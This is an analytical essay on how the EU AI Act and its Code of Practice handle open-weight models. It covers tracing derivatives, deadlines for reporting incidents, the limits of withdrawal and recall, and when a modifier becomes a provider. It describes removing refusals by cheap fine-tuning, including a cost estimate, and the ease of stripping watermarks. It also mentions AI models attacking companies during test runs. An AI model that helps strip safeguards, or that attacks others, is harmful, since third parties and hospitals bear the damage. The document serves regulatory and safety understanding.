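Even when somebody reports an incident, the provider has to establish that its model was involved. The attackers may have used a derivative with a new name, or investigators may have only a piece of malicious code and no model at all. There are several ways to look for a connection:

| Evidence | How it works | What the investigator needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
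| Declared ancestry | The maker of a derivative names the original model in its description | The derivative's public page | The maker leaves the name out or gives a false one |
| Fingerprint | The model has recognisable habits, or its developer has trained it to give an odd answer to a secret prompt | Outputs, or a way to put questions to the suspect model | Further training can weaken or remove it |
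| Watermark | The software that runs the model steers its choice of words or pixels into a hidden statistical pattern | A large enough sample of output | A holder can run the model without the watermark, or alter the output |
| Comparison of weights | The numbers in a lightly modified model usually stay close to the original's | The files of both models | Nobody obtains the files, or extensive changes hide the similarity |

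Watermarks are the obvious way to trace a model when investigators have only text, but they are weakest for open-weight models. Rao and colleagues cite research that users can easily remove watermarks from AI-generated text, and that watermarks alone are too unreliable to establish who is accountable. Tse and colleagues warn that people can remove any labelling built into published weights, which also makes it harder to find the source after an incident. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence about which model somebody used.

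Image generators raise similar problems. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes two scenarios involving low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in which somebody trains a small set of extra weights instead of changing the whole model. In one, an operator adapts a published model, sells access to it in breach of the licence and claims that it is an unrelated model. Further training could remove the fingerprints that the original would leave in its images, so an auditor needs a test that can tell the original's descendants from any other model. In the other, somebody trains a model on illegal content but claims to be offering the original. The provider could then be wrongly blamed for output that its unmodified model would have refused to produce.

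Comparing weights is more promising, but investigators need the files. If police seize a server holding an exact copy of the published model, a checksum is enough to identify it. Identifying a derivative takes more work, and attackers who use a model through somebody else's service may have no model files on their own machines.

Declared ancestry is the easiest evidence to collect at scale. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, collected data on all 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. They used model descriptions, tags and repository names to reconstruct 1,033,781 links between a model and the model it came from. They then followed 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses, and checked whether the restrictions were still visible in 133,812 descendants up to ten steps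 away. A step might be further training, merging two models or compressing one to run on cheaper hardware.

The share of descendants that still displayed the restrictions halved about every 1.31 steps, which on the fitted curve leaves roughly a fifth after three steps. Xu and colleagues also measured how often the public record allowed any conclusion about which restrictions applied. It did for only 38% of models after one step. The share rose to around half over the next few steps, then fell to 9% by the seventh. Most failures came from missing licence information, and some from contradictory information about a model's ancestors.

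This happens because a derivative inherits its parent's abilities through the weights, whereas the licence terms are in a separate description that each new uploader has to copy. The team compared this with packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, where each package lists the others it needs in machine-readable form. Licence strictness fell there too, from 1.00 on their scale to 0.53 after one step, but then levelled off at 0.30 to 0.42 after three to five steps. The two measures differ, so the comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

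For incident reporting, these figures are too pessimistic in one way and too optimistic in another. They measure whether licence terms can still be found, but a provider investigating an attack has more need to know which model the attacker's model was derived from. The million links that Xu and colleagues recovered suggest that a provider could map many of its model's descendants automatically, even where the licence information has vanished. But the links come from what uploaders disclosed, so the map would omit models whose origin was hidden, as well as models never put on Hugging Face. It would also contain false leads. When the team used another AI model to check a sample, their method had correctly recognised only 68.9% of the repositories that had no parent.

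A platform could improve the record by requiring every uploader to declare a licence. Xu and colleagues simulated such a rule, with the restrictive option as the default if no ancestor's terms were available. At present, fewer than 20% of descendants have a usable record by the seventh step. If a platform enforced the rule for three quarters of the models with missing information, the record would stay usable for almost 20 steps on average, though the result varied widely between simulations. Rules that only passed on an ancestor's licence had no effect below 50% enforcement, because many families have no ancestor with a clear licence. For deeper families, Xu and colleagues recommend technical proof of origin that travels with the weights, but acknowledge that these methods are at an early stage.

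*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) similarly notes that attribution weakens each time a model is copied and modified. Derivatives also drift from the model the provider tested. A provider that monitors only its own download page may therefore miss the versions whose behaviour it knows least about.

### Documented misuse

Published evidence on open-weight models mostly describes patterns of misuse rather than single incidents with a date, a victim and an identified model. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also cite 2025 research that identified variants of open-weight models further trained for malicious tasks. People often share these modified models, so investigators can examine them directly instead of inferring their origin from the damage.

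These findings are serious, but they do not show how Commitment 9 would work in practice. Child sexual abuse material is one of the Code's examples of content that signatories should consider when identifying risks. But the reporting duty covers only models with systemic risk, and most image generators are probably trained with far less compute than the threshold for that class. A collection of malicious variants also does not show which of them, if any, led to a particular harm.

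When models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked other companies during test runs, the developers could examine what the models had done because they were running them. To investigate a similar attack by a private copy of an open-weight model, someone would need the attacker's computer. Incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, so the shortage of well-documented cases involving open weights is weak evidence that such cases are rare.

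### When the duty to report begins

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition of a serious incident refers to an AI system, but Article 55 puts the duty on the provider of a model. Published weights become a system only when someone adds software to run them, and an attacker who does so is very unlikely to report the consequences. The Commission's guidelines address this mismatch by also counting incidents and malfunctions of the model itself.

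A provider would be unwise to assume that a derivative's role in an attack never concerns it. A derivative doing exactly what a criminal trained it to do is not obviously a "malfunction", but the definition also covers incidents, and Recital 115, as reproduced by the European Commission, refers to harm caused by the "use of the model". The Code's reporting requirements also cover how safeguards were circumvented and provide for reports from downstream modifiers, which would make little sense if the duty excluded deliberate misuse or modified models.

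A model can contribute to harm indirectly, so an attack might be reportable even if the model only wrote one convincing email at the start. The Code limits the burden in such cases by letting the provider match its resources to the severity of the incident and the model's degree of involvement. Under the recitals, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make cautious providers more willing to report.

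Under Article 55, providers must report without undue delay. Measure 9.3 sets specific deadlines for signatories, and allows exceptions only in exceptional circumstances:

| Result of the incident | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of the weights | 5 days |
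| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Weekends presumably count, since the Code uses "days" here but "business days" for several other deadlines. Until the incident is resolved, the signatory must send an updated report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. If several similar incidents happen within the reporting period, the signatory may cover them in its reports on the first incident, as long as it meets that incident's deadlines.

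The reporting deadlines run from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. An open-weight provider might learn this months after the attack, or never. But the deadlines apply even if the signatory only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, and it is sensible to count from when it first has that suspicion. Otherwise, a provider could use the difficulty of tracing derivatives to delay its report indefinitely.

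A provider might also be tempted not to look for incidents, since the reporting deadline starts to run only once it is aware of one. Measures 3.5 and 9.1 of the Code reduce this incentive, because ignoring obvious public sources would breach them. They are less effective for private copies, where diligent and careless providers alike may find nothing.

### A hypothetical attack on a hospital

Suppose a signatory publishes a model's weights in January. In March, a stranger uploads a derivative with the refusals removed, and somebody else trains that derivative further on hacking material. On 1 September, criminals use the result to attack a hospital. They lock its patient records and demand a ransom, and the hospital has to send emergency patients elsewhere. A security company finds the model's files on a server the criminals had rented. On 20 September, it publishes a report with evidence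 that the model descends from the signatory's, and the signatory reads the report the next day.

The signatory now has a reasonable suspicion, so the reporting deadlines run from 21 September, almost three weeks after the attack. The first report on a cyberattack is due within five days, by 26 September. If the disruption is irreversible, for instance because the hospital has permanently lost records it needs to operate, the deadline is 23 September. The signatory cannot easily judge this from outside, so it is safer to report within two days and correct the details later. If it learns that a patient died because of the delay in treatment, a ten-day limit also applies to reporting the death.

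Measure 9.2 lists nine pieces of information to report. The signatory could fill in some of them much better than others:

| Information | Can the provider supply it? | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | Yes, at least approximately | The hospital and the press |
| 2. Harm and victims | Mostly | The hospital and public authorities |
| 3. Chain of events | In part | The security company and the police |
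| 4. Model involved | Probably | A comparison of the seized files with the published weights |
| 5. Material describing the model's involvement | In part | The security company's report |
| 6. The provider's own response | Yes | The provider |
| 7. Recommendations to the authorities | Yes | The provider |
| 8. Root cause, including outputs, inputs and failed safeguards | Only in small part | The criminals' computers, if anything remains on them |
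| 9. Related patterns from monitoring | In part | Forums, public derivatives and other incident reports |

The initial report needs only the first seven items, most of which the provider can collect from other people or write itself. The provider can name the model involved because somebody found the files. If the security company had found only the malicious program, the provider might have had only a suspicion, probably one too weak to report.

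The missing logs matter most for the eighth item, which calls for a description of the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs. A host could look up the criminals' account and see what they asked, how the model answered and which filter failed. The open-weight provider cannot see any of this. It knows that somebody removed the refusals, which explains one failed safeguard, but not whether the model found the weakness in the hospital's network or only edited the ransom note.

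The provider could narrow this down by obtaining the derivative, if it is still online or the investigators share it, and testing whether it finds the weakness the criminals used. A clear failure would suggest that they relied on their own skill or another tool. Success would show that the model could have done the work, though not that it did. The criminals' software may also have saved their conversations with the model, but the police would hold that evidence and may have good reasons not to share it during an investigation.

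The Code allows for such gaps. Signatories must provide the information "to the best of their knowledge" and record what they do not yet have. A report that leaves the inputs blank, explains why and describes the experiment could therefore comply. The AI Office would learn that an attack had happened and which family of models was involved, but it would have much less information for deciding which safeguard to improve. The ninth item has a similar gap. The provider may have seen people recommending the derivative on a forum in June, but it cannot count the others who have tried the same attack and failed.

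The hospital example also shows why providers should prepare before an incident. A provider that already had a list of its model's declared descendants, a contact at the security company and a method for comparing weights could confirm the connection within hours, while one starting from nothing would use up most of a two-day deadline finding the right people to ask.

### When monitoring and reporting end

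Samwald and colleagues define post-market monitoring as starting when a model goes on the market and ending with its "retirement", when it is no longer available there. Retiring a hosted model also ends its use, because nobody can reach it once the provider switches it off. Retiring an open-weight model closes only the provider's download page, so people can keep using the copies they already have.

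The definition does not specify whose supply must end. If only the provider's own page matters, the provider can stop monitoring the day after it takes the page down. If other companies still offer the model to European customers, one can argue that it is still on the market and that monitoring must continue. The first reading fits the word "retirement", which suggests a decision by the provider. The second better fits the Code's aim of managing systemic risk, but the provider's duty would then last until other companies stopped offering the model.

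Commitment 9 continues to apply after a provider retires its model. It requires signatories to deal with serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which in the Commission's view includes a model's use. A provider that retired its model in 2027 and learned of an attack with an old copy in 2029 should therefore still report it. But by then the provider may have stopped looking for incidents, and the reporting deadline starts only when it becomes aware of one. Measure 9.1 only partly closes this gap. Under it, signatories should keep reviewing police reports, incident databases and similar sources, but the measure doesn't specify how thoroughly they should do so for a retired model. This gives a provider some reason to retire a troublesome open-weight model early, when people may be using more copies than ever.

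A provider could avoid the problem by committing in its Framework to monitor a model for as long as it remains in significant use. Download figures from public platforms and the number of new derivatives would give a rough indication of use. Monitoring an old model that newer ones have overtaken need not cost much.

The other end point is the resolution of an incident. Under the glossary, an incident is resolved once the signatory has adopted "corrective measures" that repair the harm where possible and assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. In the hospital example, the signatory might help investigators understand the derivative, ask the platform to remove it, publish advice for other hospitals and reassess the model's risks. It could then declare the incident resolved and send its final report within 60 days, even though the criminals still had the model.

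The wording suggests that an incident can be resolved while copies of the derivative are still in circulation, since it requires the signatory to have adopted measures, not to have eliminated the danger. This reading is also more practical. If the incident stayed unresolved until the copies were gone, the signatory would owe the AI Office an update every four weeks for years, usually with nothing new to report. But the measures must still "mitigate" the risk, so a provider that only published a statement of regret would have trouble calling the incident resolved.

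Resolving an incident ends the reporting on that attack, but a later attack with the same derivative would trigger new reporting deadlines. The signatory must keep its documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later.

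## What can withdrawal or recall achieve once copies are public?

A signatory resolves an incident by adopting corrective measures. For faulty products, these are usually withdrawal, which stops further supply, and recall, which retrieves or disables what people already have. A provider of published weights can still do much to stop further supply but very little to retrieve or disable existing copies. The Act and the Code nevertheless provide for both measures without distinguishing open from hosted models.

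### What the two words mean for a model

Article 55(1)(c) mentions "possible corrective measures" only as something providers must report on. The duty to take them comes from the general duty to mitigate systemic risk and, for signatories, from Measure 4.2. If a signatory finds a model's risks unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the signatory to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary".

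The Code does not define withdrawal or recall. The glossary by Samwald and colleagues gives terms defined in Article 3 of the Act the same meaning as in the Act, but Article 3 defines these two only for AI systems. Article 3(16) defines recall as any measure "aiming to achieve" the return to the provider, removal from service or disabling of the use of a system that deployers already have. Article 3(17) defines withdrawal as any measure "aiming to prevent" further supply of a system still in the supply chain. The 2026 amendments, as shown in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, leave both definitions unchanged.

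The definition of withdrawal fits models fairly well, because published weights have a supply chain of download platforms and hosting companies. Recall fits badly because returning a file achieves nothing if the holder keeps a copy, only the holder can take a private copy out of service, and ordinary weights contain no switch that would let the provider disable them. The definition of recall also concerns systems in the hands of deployers, a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so read literally it does not cover an amateur's private copy.

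Article 3(16) defines a recall by what a measure is "aiming" to achieve. A provider that seriously tries to get holders to delete a model could therefore say it has carried out a recall even if some copies remain, just as a manufacturer can recall a faulty heater even if some heaters stay in people's homes. But Measure 4.2 sets a higher standard, since the signatory's measures must "ensure" that the risks "are and will remain acceptable". A signatory could complete a recall under Article 3(16) and still fall short of Measure 4.2.

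### What the Commission can request

The Commission can also demand these steps. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission's own copy of the current text, lists three kinds of request that it may make to a provider where "necessary and appropriate":

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain duties that are not specific to systemic risk;
- mitigation measures, if an evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level;
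- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The first item in Article 93's list of measures omits Article 55, which sets out the systemic-risk duties. The Commission therefore has to either evaluate the model first or request its restriction, withdrawal or recall to enforce those duties through Article 93. The text sets no further condition for this most drastic kind of request, although the Commission would need evidence that it was necessary.

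Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request to withdraw or recall a model. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its side, and the fine must be proportionate. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, adds rules on written observations and access to the file. These procedures take time, and people can keep downloading the model in the meantime unless the provider closes the download page.

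The AI Office has stronger powers over some AI systems than over models. Under the new Articles 75a to 75c, if the same company develops a model and a system based on it, the office can generally order corrective action and impose periodic payments of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. An open-weight developer's own chatbot would normally fall under these rules, while its published weights fall under Article 93. Article 101 sets out no comparable payments for models, so open-weight providers do not face a penalty that could grow for as long as anyone kept a copy.

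### Where the Code's loop breaks

Signatories must keep assessing a model after release. Under Measure 1.2, they run lighter tests at chosen trigger points and consider monitoring results and serious incidents. If new evidence materially undermines the justification in the Model Report, Measure 7.6 requires them to update the report based on a new full assessment, though they need not repeat parts that are still appropriate. Grounds for an update include better testing methods that show the earlier assessment was wrong, which is especially relevant to published weights because attackers' methods keep improving.

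Suppose a signatory publishes a model in January, and in June researchers describe a training method that lifts its biology scores above the signatory's limit. The signatory must update its Model Report "within a reasonable amount of time" and send the update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. If the reassessment took a month, a model as popular as gpt-oss-120b would be downloaded about three million more times before it was finished.

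The signatory should therefore close the download page as soon as the evidence looks credible and finish the assessment afterwards, because it cannot reverse downloads that happen while it waits. If the alarm is false, the signatory can reopen the page and has lost a few weeks of distribution. Measure 4.2 supports this order because it already applies when a signatory can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable.

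Once the signatory has found the risks unacceptable, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model, add safeguards and reassess it. These steps can solve the problem for a hosted model because the provider can repair the service and then show that the repair works. If the weights have been published, however, new safeguards do not reach the old copies, and the next assessment must still count those copies if they are in wide use. The signatory may therefore find the risks unacceptable again, in which case the Code provides only for repeating the same steps.

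The condition of acceptable risk also applies to the model's "use", which in the glossary includes use by others. Read literally, this would require the signatory to stop everyone else who has a copy from using it.

The loop can still end, but mostly for reasons outside the provider's control. Defenders might fix the weaknesses that the model helps people exploit, or the old copies might fall out of use as better models replace them. Closing the main sources might slow the spread enough for the signatory to judge the remaining risk acceptable, but it would need evidence for that judgement, which is hard to find.

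### What each step reaches

| Step | Whom it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the provider's download page | People who have not yet downloaded the model | Existing copies and other download sites |
| Asking platforms to remove copies and derivatives | People looking for public copies under recognisable names | Renamed derivatives, private copies and file-sharing networks |
| Changing the licence | New recipients, and companies that respect licences | Earlier recipients with irrevocable rights, and anybody who ignores licences |
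| Publishing a corrected version | Users who want to be rid of the fault | People who want the fault, and people who never hear of the update |
| Warning users and defenders | Possible victims, whoever holds the model | People who do not get the warning or cannot act on it |
| Ending the provider's own hosting | Customers of that service | Customers of other hosts, and private copies |

The first two steps mainly hinder people with little skill. Tse and colleagues divide potential users of a frontier open-weight model into four groups, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to well-resourced actors comparable to the developer's team. An ordinary user who cannot find a working copy with a few searches may give up, but a professional team that downloaded the weights on the first day is unaffected.

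Withdrawal may work better for the very large models covered by Article 55 than for open models in general. Few people own the hardware to run the largest open-weight models, so most of their users probably depend on companies that host them. If those companies agreed to stop, casual access would largely end. The same agreement would achieve much less for a model that runs on a laptop. Even for the largest models, though, withdrawal is weakest against the wealthy and skilled groups that can run them themselves.

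Tse and colleagues consider platforms the main means of intervention left after release, but a platform first has to find the copies. Casper and colleagues note that platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify and remove models that break site rules.

Xu and colleagues' map of declared ancestry could give a platform a list of likely derivatives, but some of its links are false, which matters more if the platform uses it to decide which models to delete. Methods that compare weights could identify renamed copies and rule out unrelated models. Casper and colleagues describe tests of whether two models were trained independently, and techniques for reconstructing a family tree from weights alone. Running these methods on every upload would be a large task.

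A platform might also refuse to remove copies. Article 93 lets the Commission make requests to providers, and a platform that only stores other people's models is not normally their provider. The provider can ask the platform to remove them, and many platforms would probably cooperate in a serious case, but the AI Act gives the provider no right to require it.

### Changing the licence

Measure 4.2 gives "adjusting licenses or usage restrictions" as an example of restricting a model's availability. A provider can put stricter terms on future downloads from its own page, but its options for earlier downloads depend on the licence it chose.

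The Apache 2.0 licence, one of the most common for open models, expressly grants perpetual and irrevocable copyright permission, so a recipient who keeps to its terms can go on using the model and pass it on. The MIT licence, another common one, does not mention revocation, so whether it can be revoked is open to dispute. A provider could write a licence that lets it end everybody's rights if the model proves dangerous. But users would then have to build products on a model they might lose the right to use at any time, and the licence might no longer count as free and open-source.

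Even a valid licence termination has limited force. Copyright may not cover weights, and the notice has to reach people who may hold the model under another name. Many of them would never see it, because licence terms tend to disappear after a few generations of derivatives.

A licence change can still influence businesses. A cloud company that hosts the model can be identified and sued, and has a reputation to protect, so it may stop offering a version that the developer has withdrawn. This affects criminals only indirectly, by removing one convenient place to use the model.

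### Corrected versions and warnings

A corrected version works best against accidents. Suppose thousands of companies have built products with a coding model that regularly writes programs with a particular security flaw. These companies want the flaw gone, and they can fix it by switching to the corrected version. Tse and colleagues point out that a flaw in a widely used base model can cause similar failures in many products at once, and that open-weight updates help only if the developers of those products choose to adopt them.

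If the fault is that the model helps too much with attacks, would-be attackers will prefer the old version. The provider also may not be able to publish a repair immediately, because a deliberate change that triggers a Model Report update needs a completed reassessment first. This rule prevents a hasty repair from introducing a new danger, but at first the provider may be able to offer only removal and warnings.

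Warnings can reduce the harm from copies that nobody can retrieve by helping potential targets protect themselves. If a provider learns that its model is unusually good at breaking into a type of hospital software, it can tell the manufacturer, which can fix the weakness for every hospital that installs the update. Tse and colleagues treat society's capacity to withstand attacks as one of four factors in setting risk limits. Their examples include better cybersecurity and having companies that make DNA screen their orders. They also recommend shared early-warning and incident-response arrangements.

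A public warning also tells attackers which model to look for. The provider can warn the manufacturer privately first and publish the details once a fix is available, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws. This works less well for biological risks, where defenders may need years to prepare and there may be no single company to contact.

Removal can also hurt defenders. Open weights let a hospital's security team run and adapt a model on its own computers, without sending sensitive data to another company. If the provider removes the model everywhere it can, law-abiding people who haven't yet downloaded it lose access, while criminals who already have copies keep them. A provider should weigh this loss against the number of new misusers that removal would stop. That number will be larger for a newly released model that is easy to misuse.

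Ending the provider's own hosted service has a similar drawback. The service may have filters and logs that copies run by others lack, so closing it may push customers to a less careful host and remove the provider's best source of information about misuse. If the filters work, it will often be better to end downloads and keep the service open.

### Does removal reduce use?

There is little evidence on what withdrawal or recall can achieve once copies are public. Casper and colleagues claim that ending service can make a model much less accessible, but they give no figure. Tse and colleagues write that if a developer reclassifies a published model as unacceptably risky, mitigation must shift to "ecosystem-level responses", but they do not estimate how much these responses would achieve.

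In April 2024, a Microsoft research team published the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2 and took them down about a day later, saying it had missed a required toxicity test. People who had already downloaded the weights uploaded them again under other accounts. The model remained available even though the team had acted much faster than a reassessment under the Code, which could take weeks.

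The removal may still have had some effect. Some people who would have used the model may never have found the new copies, and companies may have avoided a version that Microsoft no longer offered. To measure the effect, researchers would need download figures for all copies before and after a removal, and some estimate of private use. Platforms have part of this data. Without all of it, a signatory can report which pages it closed but has little basis for claiming that withdrawal reduced the risk by a particular amount.

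### Could a developer build in a recall?

A provider could recall a model if the copies needed something that it still controlled. Casper and colleagues review several designs of this kind, mainly as intermediate steps before full release:

- In split deployment, users hold part of the model and the provider keeps the remaining layers on its own server. Switching off the server would stop every copy, but attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part, especially if it is small. Text generation also becomes slower, because the two parts have to communicate for every piece of output.
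- Hardware locking ties a model to approved, secure machines. It requires specialised equipment that smaller developers and users may not be able to afford.
- With homomorphic encryption, a form of encryption that allows computation on data without decrypting it, the provider could publish an encrypted model and remain the only one able to prepare inputs for it. Existing systems can handle models with only tens of millions of parameters, while the largest open-weight models have many billions.

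Tse and colleagues mention a related idea in which graphics processors run a model only after an authorised decryption step. They call such approaches promising but note that nobody has demonstrated them at the scale of the most capable models.

These designs also give up much of what makes open weights attractive. Casper and colleagues do not count split, hardware-locked or encrypted models as open-weight releases in the usual sense, because users cannot run the full model independently. A hospital that chose open weights so that no outside company could cut it off would gain little from a model that can be switched off remotely. For now, a provider that wants to be able to recall a model has to keep at least part of it to itself.

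### An order that nobody can fully carry out

Suppose the Commission asks a provider to recall a model with a million copies in circulation. The provider takes down its download page, writes to the platforms and warns its users, but most copies remain. The legal effect of the request is open to dispute, and no court has decided such a case.

The provider could argue that the request has no force because nobody can fulfil it. In *Scuola Elementare Maria Montessori v Commission* (2018), the Court of Justice recognised as a general principle that no one is obliged to do the impossible. This gives the argument some support, but the outcome of the case weakens it. Italy had given unlawful tax relief to certain non-commercial bodies, and the Commission had not ordered Italy to recover the money because Italian databases lacked the necessary information. The Court annulled that part of the decision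 because the Commission had not examined whether other methods could recover at least some of the money. State aid is a different field, but the same reasoning would require a provider to do the parts of a recall that are possible.

A recall request is more naturally read as creating a duty of best efforts. Article 3(16) defines recall by its aim, a fine requires intent or negligence, and a provider that has taken every useful step has probably not been negligent. The 2026 amendments use a comparable standard for certain AI systems that can generate non-consensual intimate images. From 2 December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's text bans placing such a system on the market if generating such images is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, unless the system has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The safeguards must also serve "to correct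 observed or reported misuse", but the rule does not require that correction always succeed.

The objection to a best-efforts standard is that it favours the provider that gave up control. If a hosted model and a published one prove equally dangerous, the host must shut its model down, while the open-weight provider can comply by sending letters. A company could prefer publication because it would have fewer duties afterwards. The objection is weaker if the law sets a strict standard for the decision to release, and the Code's rule that a signatory may proceed only if the risk is acceptable gives the AI Office a basis for applying one. A provider that knew it could never recall the model should have allowed for that in its safety margin. If it did not, the Commission could fine it for failing to mitigate the risk before release, whatever it did later.

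This approach also has a limit. A provider may have assessed its model carefully and published it with a generous safety margin, and an unforeseeable discovery may still make it dangerous two years later. Treating every such discovery as proof of an earlier mistake would make the provider liable for risks it could not have foreseen. In that case, the law can reasonably require only best efforts after the discovery.

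The Commission can do most while the weights are still private. If a provider first offers a model as a hosted service, the model is already on the market, and the Commission could plausibly use its Article 93 power to request restrictions on availability to ask the provider not to publish the weights. Some developers release models in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first had vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A regulator that raised concerns during the early stages could still have changed the outcome.

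For weights that are already public, binding commitments under Article 93(3) may be the most practical tool. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A provider could promise to close its download page within a day, send platforms a list of known derivatives, warn named software manufacturers and report download figures every month. The Commission could check each of these promises, but not a promise to bring back every copy.

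## Who carries the duties when others modify the weights?

Commitments under Article 93(3) bind only the provider that offers them, but other people make most of the derivatives that cause concern. Under Recital 97 of the Act, modifying a general-purpose model may turn it into a new one. No article specifies when the modifier becomes the new model's provider, although the Act has such rules for high-risk AI systems, as the law firm Freshfields points out. The Commission answered this question for general-purpose models in its guidelines of July 2025.

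### The one-third threshold

The European Commission considers a downstream modifier to be a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator for such a change is whether the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, a fixed threshold applies. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. The Commission prefers a threshold relative to the original model's compute because training on the same amount of text takes more compute on a large model than on a small one.

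The annex to the guidelines lists which compute to count. This includes compute used to generate private training text, even samples the modifier discards, but not compute used for testing the finished model or for failed experiments. Merges of two models' weights are harder to classify. A merge takes almost no computation, but the annex adds the compute that went into the merged weights to the new model's total. If that rule applies to modifications, a hobbyist who merges two very large models could become the provider of a model with systemic risk. But the rule also covers weights used as the starting point for further training, so applying it strictly would put every fine-tune over the threshold. The Commission can hardly have meant that, and the status of merges remains unclear.

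The Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines. The publication page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists only the original text, and the Swedish version still did so in late August 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *EU AI Act News* (2026), gives two different 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose AI, but these are probably mistakes because it describes the same 10²³ criterion as the original.

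### A cheap fine-tune, in numbers

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 12.5 trillion tokens and publishes the weights. A common approximation is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.25 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is above the systemic-risk threshold. Someone who modifies the model would become a provider if the modification used a third of the original training compute, or 10²⁵ FLOP.

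Somebody now trains the model to stop refusing, using 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each and going through them five times. Those 5 million tokens take 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10⁶) = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 830,000 times less than the threshold. If each processor performs 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the job takes about 11 processor-hours, or roughly $33 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. The attacker would have to rent several dozen processors at once to hold so large a model, and might need a few attempts. Much more ambitious modifications of the same model also stay below the threshold:

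| Modification | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the weights directly, without training | No training compute | None |
| Removing refusals with 5 million tokens | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1/830,000 |
| Training on 305 million tokens, as in the largest attack by O'Brien and colleagues | 7.3 × 10²⁰ | 1/14,000 |
| Spending $2 million on computing at the same prices | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1/14 |

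The last row corresponds to the kind of attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, with a seven-figure budget. The amount of compute also doesn't distinguish harmful changes from useful ones. A hospital that teaches the model its own medical vocabulary may well use more compute than someone who removes the model's refusals.

Since the threshold is only an indicator, the Commission could argue that removing safeguards significantly changes a model's systemic risk, however little compute it takes. The wording permits this, because a significant change in systemic risk is enough by itself to make a modifier a provider. But according to the Commission's FAQ, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically above the one-third threshold. The guidelines also expressly allow exceptions to the compute criterion for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, but contain no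 such passage for modifiers. A modifier far below the threshold therefore has good reason to think it is not a provider.

Classifying someone who uploads a stripped model under a pseudonym as a provider might achieve little. The Act's definition of supply requires a commercial activity, and uploading a model for no gain may not count as one. Hacker and co-authors, writing in *Computer Law & Security Review*, call the legal implications of modifying general-purpose models "highly uncertain".

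### The duties of a modifier above the threshold

The Commission acknowledges that few modifiers may cross the threshold today and calls the criterion primarily forward-looking. It has published two slightly inconsistent accounts of the duties of those who do cross it.

Recital 109 limits a modifier's obligations to the modification. The modifier documents what it changed, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content cover only the data it added. The Commission's FAQ mentions only this limited duty. But if the original was a model with systemic risk, the guidelines presume that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55.

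The FAQ probably summarises the ordinary documentation rules, while the guidelines address systemic risk specifically, so a cautious modifier should follow the guidelines. The modifier also could not easily limit an Article 55 assessment to its own change. If extra training in chemistry makes a model dangerous, the danger comes from the new training combined with everything the model had already learned.

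### What the original provider still owes

If a modification falls below the threshold, the derivative has no provider of its own, and the guidelines do not settle whether the original provider remains responsible for it. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle includes any later development by the provider or on its behalf, but "different considerations apply" if another actor modifies the model. The section on those considerations explains only when the modifier becomes a provider.

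The Commission places Article 55 duties on modifiers above the threshold because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such large changes will affect the systemic risk. This suggests that the original provider can foresee smaller changes and should have included them in its own assessment. The Code supports this reading, since it lists vulnerability to the removal of guardrails among the sources of risk, whoever removes them.

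Under the Code, a derivative with its refusals removed matters because it is a foreseeable result of publication, whereas in the guidelines' account of the lifecycle, it matters who did the further training. The texts are compatible if the original provider has to anticipate derivatives that cost little to make, but doesn't have to treat each one as a version of its own model. Before release, the provider must show that the risk is acceptable even when others have removed the refusals. Afterwards, it must monitor for signs of harm, report serious incidents and reassess the model if a derivative undermines its justification.

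On this reading, the signatory does not have to document or test every derivative, or get each one taken down. In the hospital attack described earlier, it would have had to anticipate that others could remove the model's refusals and cheaply train it on hacking material, and it would have had to report the attack. Nobody would have had to evaluate the derivative before a stranger uploaded it.

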